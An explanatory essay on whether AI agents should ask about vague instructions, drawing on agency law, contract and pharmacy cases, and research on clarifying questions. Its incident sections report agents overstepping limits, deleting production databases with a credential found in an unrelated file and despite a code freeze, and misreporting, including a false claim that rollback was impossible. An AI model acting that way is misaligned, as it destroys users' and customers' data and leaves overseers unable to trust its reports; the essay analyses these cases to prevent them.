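# Must AI agents be designed to ask, or to read vague goals conservatively?

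## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a vague goal?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. If a chatbot misreads a question, the reader can ignore the bad answer, but an agent that misreads a request may delete a folder or send an email before anyone checks. People give agents goals in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. When the missing part matters, must the agent ask, choose the reading that does least harm if wrong, or decline the job? Any such duty falls on the designer, meaning whoever shapes the agent's behavior, whether that is the company that trains the model, the maker of the software around it, or the firm that configures the two into a product.

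### How an agent works

An agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with a harness, ordinary software that gives the model tools, permissions and a way to reach the user. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together in agents that write and run code. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, and the harness runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the turn is over. Because the model can act only through the harness, designers can use training and instructions to make bad proposals less likely, and code in the harness to block them.

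Harnesses come with approval modes. In the strictest, the user approves every action. A middle mode allows low-risk edits and requires approval for everything else. In the loosest, the agent runs without approvals, sometimes inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits how far a mistake can spread. A confirmation gate requires approval before a defined kind of action, whether or not the agent is in doubt. Ji and colleagues see practice moving toward looser modes, partly because people tire of approving things. They cite a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Without these gates, the agent's own judgment is the only check before an irreversible step, one whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo.

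### What an ordinary request leaves out

Suppose a user at a small firm tells an agent to "free up space in our storage account". The agent can list, move and delete files. It finds some folders that hold the only copy of the firm's client records, but nobody has opened them for a long time and their names suggest they are no longer needed.

This instruction is underspecified because it leaves open the intended action, its target, its scope or its limits. Ji and colleagues classify these gaps by adapting a US access control standard that describes a request by its action, object and environment. The storage request leaves all three unclear. The agent could free space by deleting files, compressing them or moving them to a cheaper service. The request doesn't name a folder or indicate whether the account is a scratch area or holds files the firm must not lose. The user has also set no limit,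 so the agent cannot tell how much space would be enough.

None of this makes the user careless. A colleague who had worked at the firm for a year would need only that one sentence, because they would know what the folders are. The user probably thinks it obvious that the firm keeps client records, and people rarely write down what is obvious to them. Listing every exception could take longer than clearing the account by hand. Sometimes the user does not know the missing fact either, and mistakenly believes that another copy exists.

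An agent guesses when it acts on one plausible reading of a goal without checking it. Guessing is common. When Ji and colleagues tested agents with instructions of varying clarity, the agents hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in more than half of the runs in which they acted.

### Three duties a designer might have

A designer could have a duty to the firm to build an agent that asks. A useful clarifying question would settle which reading the user meant, such as "Do any of these folders hold the only copy of something you need?" A confirmation gate shows the user a list and a button marked "delete", and a user who assumes that old folders are disposable will press it. The user can object at that point, but the gate doesn't provide the fact that would give them a reason to.

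The second candidate is to read the goal conservatively, by choosing the plausible interpretation, or way of carrying it out, that does the least lasting damage if it is wrong. In the storage account, the agent might remove exact duplicates, move the old folders to cheaper storage, and report what it did. The agent doesn't need a reply, so this approach works at night and in long unattended jobs. But it may free less space than the user wanted.

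The agent might instead refuse to delete anything on such a vague instruction and tell the user what a workable one would contain. Like asking, this leaves the folders alone, but the agent leaves the job to the user instead of waiting for an answer and then resuming.

How much these duties require depends on the system the agent is working in as well as on the command. The same "delete" command might move folders to a trash where they can be recovered for some weeks, which is an annoyance, or it might erase them at once. In the second case, the agent has destroyed the client records as a side effect, meaning a change it caused that was not part of the goal.

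### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most later reports repeat the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system that developers keep separate from production, the live system.

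The agent tried a login that did not work. According to Crane, it then looked for an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent sent Railway a single command that deleted a volume, a unit of cloud storage, in nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and its backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

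Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane on the main point, that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which to pick. He also disclosed that whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was made. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion sent through the API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once with no undo. Railway has since given both channels the 48-hour window (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

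Railway recovered the data, a better outcome than Crane first feared. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane and Railway both had a stake in how they described the incident, since Crane had lost his customers' data and contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when the recovery became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

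Some users on X blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. The exchange matters to the designer's duty because developers do leave working tokens in old files, and a designer of coding agents can foresee that.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was "vibe coding" an app on Replit, an online programming platform. He described the software in conversation and left the code to Replit's agent. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

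Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions at the time. The standing order read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr, in its own account, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. It also says the damage was possible because Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realized. A user could order a freeze, but the platform had no way to make the agent obey it.

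Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune reported that he tried it by hand and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The loss was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin said that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

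Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible", and promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones and announced a planning mode in which the agent can talk but not change anything.

### What the confessions are worth

Both incidents are famous largely because of what the agents wrote when their users questioned them. The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated, said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and added that it should have asked first. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

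These texts are not evidence of why the agents acted. A model asked for its reasons generates an explanation as it generates anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. If the conversation includes a set of rules, news of a deleted database and an owner demanding to know why, a contrite list of broken rules fits well, whatever led to the deletion. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such self-explanations are highly plausible but may not reflect the model's actual reasoning, partly because models tend to produce what people expect to hear.

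Research has not ruled out that models have some access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on that same behavior. But it also reports that models which used hints planted in a prompt acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning, and it calls the overall evidence mixed. An agent's confession might therefore be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the confession alone. The Replit agent, for example, sounded candid but made a false statement about the rollback.

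The PocketOS agent's statement that it should have asked does not support a duty to ask. The commands in the logs are much better evidence, though they record what an agent did without showing why.

### Guessing, disobeying and inventing a step

Deletions like these keep making news. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At least three different faults can lead to lost data, and asking questions prevents some of them better than others, so not every such story proves that agents should ask more.

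The agent in the storage account guesses what an unclear instruction means. A duty to ask would work as its supporters intend here, because the user probably has the missing fact and the agent could get it with one question before anything is lost.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, and the agent broke it. A freeze on code and actions plainly covers deleting a database, even if the word "changes" could be read as vague. The order allowed changes only with permission, so it already required the agent to ask. If Replit had added its own written instruction to check with the user, the agent could have ignored that too. A confirmation gate in the harness would have stopped the database command from running until Lemkin approved it. Separate databases would also have helped, because they protect live data even when an agent disobeys. SaaStr welcomed that change but doubted that the planning mode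 would enforce a freeze.

PocketOS is harder to classify, and informed readers disagree about it. Ji and colleagues treat it as a case of vagueness, because the user meant the work to stay in staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit and the agent acted on production. Abdelwahab describes an agent that took deletion to be a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. His reading fits Crane's account better. A more precise description of the staging task would be unlikely to mention deleting volumes, because nobody had deletion in mind. The agent added a drastic step of its own in pursuing a goal that may have been clear enough. If the agent also mistook a production volume for a staging one, as it confessed, it was wrong about Railway's system and could have checked by looking the volume up.

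The agent also had a standing rule, but it applies less clearly to this case than Crane suggests. As the agent quotes it, the rule begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent may not have broken the rule as written. It plainly went against the rule's purpose, though, because any sensible employee would see that a ban on the smaller harm extends to the larger one.

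A duty to ask only when an instruction is unclear might have changed nothing at PocketOS, since the agent could have found no ambiguity in its instruction and gone on to the deletion. A duty to ask before every irreversible step would have covered the case. Crane would surely have said no if the agent had told him it was about to delete a volume with a token it had found in another file. But the agent would still have had to recognize the step as irreversible, and at Railway, whether a deletion was irreversible depended on which channel the command went through.

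For this reason a gate in software looks more dependable than a rule the model is supposed to follow. But a gate in the harness would have had to recognize the command that did the damage as destructive, and that command was a generic web request of a kind that coding agents send all the time. Crane does not mention which approval mode was on, though he quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop actions destructive to production. He proposes that the check be done by the hosting company, which knows what a delete command will do. It should require a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner.

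## What must a person do when given unclear instructions?

Courts have often had to decide who pays when someone guesses wrong about a vague instruction. A duty for designers of AI agents could draw on the law for people who act on another's behalf, for builders who bid on government contracts, or for pharmacists. None of these areas of law requires people to ask every time an instruction leaves something out.

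### Acting for someone else

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The standard American statement of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. It isn't a statute, but US courts often follow it. Section 2.02, reproduced on Open Casebook, gives a human agent authority to do what the principal has asked for or implied, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". That authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when deciding how to act. An honest belief isn't enough if no sensible person in the agent's position would have shared it.

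In Open Casebook's example, someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes hardly needs permission to use a half-inch socket and turn it counterclockwise, but they couldn't take the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Between these extremes, implied authority can be broad. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over roofers who ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, though they had never seen them.

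Ordinary vagueness leaves a human agent room to choose. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who must send a document overnight for up to $100. The agent could reasonably choose a $95 carrier over a $75 one if the cheaper carrier had been unreliable lately. An agent who spent $150 would exceed their authority and might have to pay the extra $50 themselves.

The same test gives much less room to delete the client records in the storage account. Erasing the only copy is not necessary to free up space when moving it somewhere cheaper would do, and under the official commentary on section 2.02, a broad discretion may not cover acts with grave consequences for the principal. Authority can also end partway through a job, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the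 principal would no longer consent. A human assistant who opened an old folder and found the only copy of some client files would probably no longer have authority to delete them.

### From fair guesses to easy questions

The English cases begin after the agent has acted, when the principal claims to have meant something else. In the 1860s a Liverpool merchant, Livingston, wrote to a trading firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar below a set price. He added that fifty tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm could get only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. Livingston refused it because he had meant a single cargo of roughly the full amount. In *Ireland v Livingston*, the House of Lords ruled for the firm on 30 April 1872 because his letter could fairly be read the way the firm had read it.

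Other courts followed the rule, including a New York court in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893, reproduced by Counsel Stack) and a court in what is now Sri Lanka in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (posted on LawNet in 2016). The Sri Lankan judgment protects an agent who "fairly and honestly" takes an instruction in one of its two senses. An early American decision, number 7,822 in *Federal Cases*, stated bluntly that courts should read ambiguous orders against whoever gave them. But an agent who received a clear order had to follow it strictly or refuse the job, which is roughly what Jason Lemkin expected when he declared a code freeze on Replit.

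Under the 1872 rule, an AI agent that guessed sensibly would be in the right and the user would bear the loss. Two later cases narrow that protection. In *Woodhouse v Nigerian Produce* (1972), cocoa buyers took a letter from the sellers to mean that they could pay one British pound for every Nigerian pound they owed. After Britain devalued its currency, the buyers tried to hold the sellers to that reading. The House of Lords ruled against them because the letter did not clearly promise it. The buyers were a separate business looking after their own interests, and could have written back to ask what the sellers meant.

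The second case applied the point to agents. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal heard a dispute between two banks over a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that anyone who relies on their own reading of an ambiguous document must have acted reasonably in doing so. When the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, he added, it may well be right for an agent to get the instructions clarified before acting if time permits, especially with modern communications (in 1983, the telephone and telex).

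Goff's cautious wording makes asking part of reasonable conduct, but it doesn't create a duty to look for doubts. Similarly, English banking law requires a bank to investigate a customer's payment order only when the bank is "on inquiry", meaning that particular circumstances call for investigation, according to *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026).

### Obvious gaps in government contracts

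If a contract term has two reasonable meanings, American courts normally read it against the party that wrote it, much as *Federal Cases* prescribes for ambiguous orders. Government contracts have an exception for "patent" ambiguities, which the Justice Department's *Ambiguities*, part of a manual for its lawyers, describes as so glaring that a reasonable contractor would notice them. A contractor who wants to rely on such a term later must try to resolve the ambiguity before bidding. Without this rule, a builder could base its bid on the cheaper reading, win the contract, and then bill the government extra for the more expensive one. Asking early also lets every competitor bid on the same terms.

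A fair reading was enough for Livingston's agents in Mauritius, but a contractor can lose under this rule even if its reading was a good one. In 1976 the US Court of Claims heard a dispute about how to divert a river during construction. The contractor planned to take the water outside the banks, and the government insisted on keeping it within them. Judge Davis wrote that the court did not need to agree with either reading of the contract. The contractor lost because it had not resolved an obvious ambiguity before bidding.

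The duty to ask can apply even if the contractor did not notice the problem. In *Triax Pacific*, a case about renovating military housing, Judge Bryson applied the rule because the ambiguities on the face of the contract would have put a reasonable contractor on notice. Blank Rome's *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities* quotes the usual test, which is whether there was an obvious omission or discrepancy "of significance" that a contractor could have found with "reasonable and customary care". A contractor has no duty to ask about a defect that ordinary care would not reveal.

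A gap in a contract can be glaring even when little money is at stake. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, summarizes a dispute over who had to supply a project's circuit breakers. The contractor argued that the breakers were too small a part of the cost for the gap to count as glaring. The court disagreed because the project could not proceed without them.

In a decision published by USPS (2020), the Postal Service's contract appeals board explained when a contractor can have an ambiguous specification read against its drafter. The contractor must show that its own reading was reasonable and, if the ambiguity was patent, that it asked about it before bidding. A contractor may stay silent about a patent ambiguity, but it then loses the benefit of this rule, so the term "duty to inquire" makes the requirement sound stronger than it is.

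### The pharmacist and the unreadable prescription

Pharmacists have a duty to clarify unclear prescriptions, because a patient who takes the wrong drug had no part in writing the prescription and often cannot tell that anything is wrong. The Florida Board of Medicine's *How have pharmacists traditionally handled a prescription that was illegible* says that pharmacists have always had the responsibility of verifying such a prescription with the physician.

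The best-known English case is *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd*. A doctor prescribed Amoxil, an antibiotic, in such poor handwriting that the pharmacist read it as Daonil, a diabetes drug, and the patient suffered brain damage. The pharmacist could have noticed that the dose did not suit Daonil and that the patient paid for the prescription, which diabetics in Britain did not have to do. The court put three quarters of the liability on the pharmacist's side and one quarter on the doctor. According to Magrath's *Illegible prescriptions* (1988), this was apparently the first case in which a patient harmed in this way successfully sued the doctor as well as the pharmacist.

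Some American courts also require pharmacists to question legible prescriptions. Goldberg Segalla's *Prescription for Negligence* reports a case in which a pharmacy repeatedly filled prescriptions that came suspiciously close together. The pharmacy argued that it only had to fill valid prescriptions correctly. The court answered that "robotic compliance" with the doctor's instructions is not due care. The American Pharmacists Association's *Dosage inadequacies on the face of a prescription* reviews another case, in which the court let a claim proceed because a jury could find the doses obviously dangerous from the prescription alone.

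This second duty has firmer limits. Freeman (2024) notes that a pharmacist in New York is usually not liable for dispensing what a doctor has duly prescribed, unless the drug was clearly wrong for the patient. Professional advice goes further than the law. The American Pharmacists Association's *Pharmacist responsibility for safe anticoagulant administration* tells pharmacists to contact the prescriber if they have "any question whatsoever" about the right product. That is sensible advice for blood thinners, but pharmacists spend "an enormous amount of time" chasing unclear handwriting, Stewart writes in *Focus on Error Prevention*, and patients wait for their medicine meanwhile.

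The distinction between an unclear prescription and a clear but dangerous one matters for AI agents. The storage request is like the unreadable prescription, while the deletion at PocketOS is closer to the dangerous dose because the step itself was alarming.

### What decides whether to ask

These rules depend on how obvious the ambiguity is, how serious and lasting the harm from a wrong guess would be, how quickly and easily the person can ask, and who drafted the instruction.

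A person usually has a duty to ask only if the problem is obvious. Contractors and banks need not inquire until something would alert a reasonable person, and Goff's remark likewise concerns ambiguity that is plain on the face of the document. But what is obvious depends on context as well as wording. The pharmacist in *Prendergast* could have caught the mistake by noticing that the patient was paying. "Free up space" looks harmless until someone opens the folders, so an agent that reads only file names will notice fewer ambiguities than a careful one. It would be odd to excuse the agent for its carelessness, and the contract cases avoid doing so by counting as obvious whatever reasonable care would have revealed.

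A person is held to a higher standard when the possible harm is more serious, as the circuit breakers and the dangerous doses show. The authorities give less guidance on whether permanence matters separately. Money can usually repair a bad sugar purchase or a bad bid, so courts applying agency and contract law rarely need to consider whether a mistake is reversible. In the pharmacy cases the harm is often permanent, but the courts treat that as part of its seriousness. An argument from human duties that irreversible steps need special care therefore rests mostly on the pharmacy cases.

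Much of the difference between 1872 and 1983 comes from how easy it was to ask. A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, and the price of sugar could have moved past Livingston's limit before an answer came back. By 1983, a telex took minutes. Asking is also easy for a pharmacist, who can telephone the prescriber, and for contractors, who must ask before bidding, when the government can answer with little effort and nobody has yet built anything on the wrong assumption.

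The drafter's identity matters because the person who writes an instruction can usually clarify it more easily than anyone else. International banking rules require instructions for a letter of credit to be "complete and precise", according to *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*. The drafter's ability to clarify is the best argument here for leaving the loss with the user of an AI agent, who wrote the vague request. But the argument is weaker for these users than for banks and government departments, which employ professional drafters, because designers sell agents partly on the promise that a plain sentence will do. It also doesn't apply to outsiders. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings at PocketOS had written no instruction, and their position was much closer to the patient's than to Livingston's.

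### Moving the duty to the designer

An AI agent cannot owe any of these duties itself. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act, and software is not a person and does not consent. Riedl and Desai point out that the law disciplines human agents through liability, and sometimes through criminal penalties. The messenger who spends $150, for example, might have to pay back $50. Neither liability nor criminal penalties work on a program, because it has nothing to lose.

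Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law applies to AI agents. *AI agent agency* argues that applying it to them is misleading because they differ from human agents. According to Jotwell's review of *Governing AI Agents*, an article by the law professor Noam Kolt, agency law offers insight into problems such as authority and loyalty but hits "a wall" when applied to non-human agents. The reviewer adds that someone other than the AI will have to pay for its mistakes. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts that the existing tools fall short but would rebuild them for AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, looks instead to accident law and finds that AI mostly fits the rules for traditional products, with some adjustments.

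*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) offers the most useful approach to a duty to ask. It treats agency law as a specification of "harms to avoid and goals to meet" rather than applying that law directly to software. Engineers then meet the specification by whatever means suit software, such as limits on what an agent can reach through other companies' systems. On this view, the four considerations describe how an agent should behave, and the designer is obliged to make it behave that way. Whether a designer who fails to do so has sold a defective product is a separate legal question.

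A designer's duty regarding unclear instructions differs from a pharmacist's. A pharmacist has the prescription in hand, whereas a designer makes the relevant choices months before the user types anything and will never see most instructions. The designer therefore cannot owe the user a question about a particular folder or database, but can owe an agent that notices obvious gaps, gives more weight to serious ones, and has a way to ask. The designer is more like the pharmacy's owner, who decides whether the computer flags a strange dose and whether staff have time to call the doctor.

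That position weakens the defense of having guessed honestly. Livingston's agents made one decision about one order, while a designer sets a policy for a huge number of orders and can learn from tests and past incidents that a certain share of guesses will destroy something. A designer who could predict that overall result will find it hard to plead good faith about each case. *Acting with AI* (2026) also includes foreseeability among the factors it takes from existing accident law to analyze harm by AI agents, along with control, authorization, reliance and departure from the assigned task.

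It is less clear whether a gap should count as obvious when a person would notice it or when an AI agent would. An agent can read every file in an account in the time a person takes to open one, so an agent using reasonable care might uncover far more than a human assistant would. But it lacks the background that makes some gaps obvious to people. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A person in the shop would have seen the price and wondered whether the user still wanted the eggs, even though "buy eggs" is not ambiguous on its face.

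The analogy between human and AI agents is most uneven on communication. An AI agent can send a question instantly and at almost no cost, which by Goff's reasoning makes the case for asking stronger than it was for any human agent. But the person may have delegated the job so that they could go to bed, and may not see the question until morning. The human cases suggest that an agent who gets no answer still should not guess. A pharmacist who cannot reach the doctor holds the prescription rather than choosing the likelier drug, unless waiting is itself dangerous. The firm in Mauritius had a better excuse for going ahead, because the chance to buy at Livingston's price might not have lasted, while old folders in a storage account will still be there in the morning.

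The firm also could not control how long a letter took to reach Liverpool, but the designer of an AI agent decides how the agent can consult its user. The designer can let it message the user's phone, or set one step aside and carry on with the rest. A designer who leaves out these options, so that the agent can only stop and wait, can hardly argue later that asking was impractical.

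## When is asking better than acting?

A careful assistant who is unsure of an instruction weighs the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble of asking. Designers can express that comparison as a calculation, and several research groups have built agents that perform it. Asking is usually the better choice by this calculation when a mistake would be serious and permanent, but another precaution is sometimes better than asking.

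### What a question is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the instruction and *L* the loss if it acts on the misreading. Let *c* be the loss from asking a question, including the user's time and any delay, and *q* the chance that the answer settles what the instruction means. Acting at once has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking has an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*, because the agent acts with the same risk as before if the answer doesn't settle the meaning. Asking is therefore better when *qpL* exceeds *c*.

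In the storage account, suppose there is a 2% chance that the old folders hold something the firm needs, and that losing it would cost $50,000. Suppose also that a question costs $5 and that nine answers in ten settle whether the folders can go. Deleting them without asking then costs $1,000 on average, and asking first costs $105. These figures are illustrative, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Asking would be worthwhile at any price up to $900, so waiting until morning for a reply is probably fine. Deleting without asking would be justified only if the chance that the folders hold something the firm needs were below about 1 in 9,000.

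The quantity *qpL* is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. Their agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the best action given those probabilities. For each question it could ask, it then simulates the possible answers, updates the probabilities and finds the best action again. The agent asks a question if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and repeats the process until no question passes this test.

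This differs from telling an agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, because the threshold doesn't depend on *L*. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches using two guessing games, one about animals, worth one point, and one about medical diagnoses, worth ten. The penalty for each question was the same in both. In the medical game, their agent kept asking for several rounds after it would have stopped under a threshold rule.

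The tests also covered choosing flights and shopping with vague requests. The baselines never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until they reached a confidence threshold. The new method matched or beat the best-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest reported gain was 1.36 points, from 3.65 to 5.01, in the guessing games. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At the highest penalty, an agent that never asked scored zero, while the new method scored −0.96 because its questions lost more points than they gained.

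Users can also answer wrongly. The owner of the storage account might mistakenly believe that a backup exists. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves that when mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of error is greater than the user's chance of error plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. Asking someone who is wrong as often as the agent is therefore doesn't help. The condition is looser for the storage account, because a user who wrongly says "keep them" wastes only some disk space.

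### A cheaper precaution than asking

The agent could also move the folders to an archive that keeps them for 30 days. Say this costs $8 in storage, plus $200 to restore them if the agent was wrong. The average cost is $12, far below the $105 for asking. Archiving costs less because it limits the loss from any mistake to $200, whereas asking leaves the full $50,000 at risk one time in ten.

An agent can also combine the two precautions. The $105 figure applies if the agent deletes the folders even after an unhelpful answer. If it archived them instead, asking would cost $5 plus a tenth of $12, or $6.20. Most of the saving comes from not deleting anything before the question is resolved.

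| What the agent does | Client records worth $50,000 | Scratch files worth $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | $1,000 | $4 |
| Asks, and deletes if the answer settles nothing | $105 | $5.40 |
| Moves the folders to the archive | $12 | $12 |
| Asks, and archives if the answer settles nothing | $6.20 | $6.20 |

For scratch files that someone could recreate for $200, deleting immediately is the cheapest option and archiving the most expensive. With these values of *p*, *q* and *c*, asking costs less than deleting only when the loss is above about $278. If there is no archive, only the top two rows apply, and the agent should ask before deleting the client records.

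The $12 figure depends on the firm noticing the mistake within 30 days, which is doubtful for folders nobody has opened in a long time. If the chance of missing that deadline is more than about one in ten, archiving costs more than asking and then deleting when the answer is unclear. A short recovery window protects data in daily use, such as the PocketOS database, much better than it protects old records. An agent that archives something therefore needs to tell the user what it moved and when the archive expires.

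An agent can also look before it acts. Opening the folders changes nothing and might show that they contain client records, which would raise *p* and make a question more clearly worthwhile. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the controller, to choose among four options: ask the user, search for information, make a change that can be undone, or make one that cannot. To get training data, they stopped agents at 1,036 points in a simulated tool-use environment, copied the environment, and forced the agent to take each available option for one turn. They then let it finish the task and recorded whether it succeeded, how much interaction it took, and whether it made an irreversible change without authorization. The controller learns to predict these three results and picks the option with the best balance.

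Adding the controller raised the benchmark's overall score by at most 0.0575 compared with the same agents running without one. It beat decision rules adapted from two earlier systems by about 0.15 and 0.14. In the training data, between 3% and 5% of runs ended in an unauthorized irreversible change, whichever option the agent had to take first, which suggests that one question doesn't offer much protection by itself. The comparison is rough because irreversible options were available at only some of the stopping points, but an agent that asks one question and then carries on as before can still do damage.

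### Turning a model's confidence into a decision to ask

All of this requires an estimate of *p*. Language models assign probabilities to the words they might produce next, but a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offered an early solution with KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

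KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right answer. It works as follows:

1. The model writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and labels them A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter, and the system reads off the probability it gave to each one.
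3. Before the robot goes into use, the designers run these two steps on about 400 practice situations where they know the right answer. For each, they record how far short of 100% the model's probability for the right answer fell. If they want the right answer on the shortlist 85% of the time, they sort the 400 shortfalls and take roughly the 341st smallest as the cutoff.
4. In a new situation, the robot shortlists every option whose shortfall is within the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, for example, it keeps everything the model considered at least 20% likely. If one option is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks the person to choose among them.

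The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is unreliable, because a worse model gets a looser cutoff and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor certain answer letters, the robot's planner still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. When a robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler rule that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Without help, the robot's plans succeeded 41% of the time. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the baselines.

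The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the practice ones and that people answer correctly. It also counts all mistakes equally, from the wrong toy on a plate to a metal bowl in a microwave, which is a serious limitation for an agent that can delete things. An 85% success rate may be fine for sorting toys, but the break-even error rate for the client records was one in 9,000. With 400 practice situations, conformal prediction cannot guarantee an error rate below about one in 400 unless it keeps every option, which means asking every time. A guarantee of one in 9,000 would take about 9,000 labeled examples that resemble real use.

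### Choosing which question to ask

KnowNo's question is always some version of "which of these did you mean?" An agent working for the storage firm could ask about dozens of things, and most of the answers would not help. A common way to choose is expected information gain, which measures how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the agent is sure and highest when every possibility is equally likely. If *G* is the user's true goal, *Q* a question, *A* the answer and *x* everything the agent has seen so far, the gain is the average over possible answers of

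*H*(*G* | *x*) − *H*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*),

where *H* stands for entropy. The first term is the uncertainty before the question and the second is what remains after the answer.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this idea to train a small, separate model that asks questions for an agent. Computing the formula exactly would mean considering every goal a user might have, so during training they reward the model by how much a question and its answer raise the probability the model assigns to the user's real goal. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by asking vague ones.

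The researchers trained the model on simulated retail customer service and tested it with five different agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Without any questions, the agents completed 23.6% of tasks on average. When the trained model asked questions on their behalf, they completed 27.3% and took only 0.3 extra steps. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and lowered the average slightly, to 23.0%. The gain from the trained model was small partly because some agents were weak. One completed only 18% of tasks even when the researchers told it everything the user wanted.

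After the agent has used a tool and seen the result, the model decides whether to ask a question. That works for a failed search, but if the tool call does something irreversible, such as deleting a database, the question comes too late.

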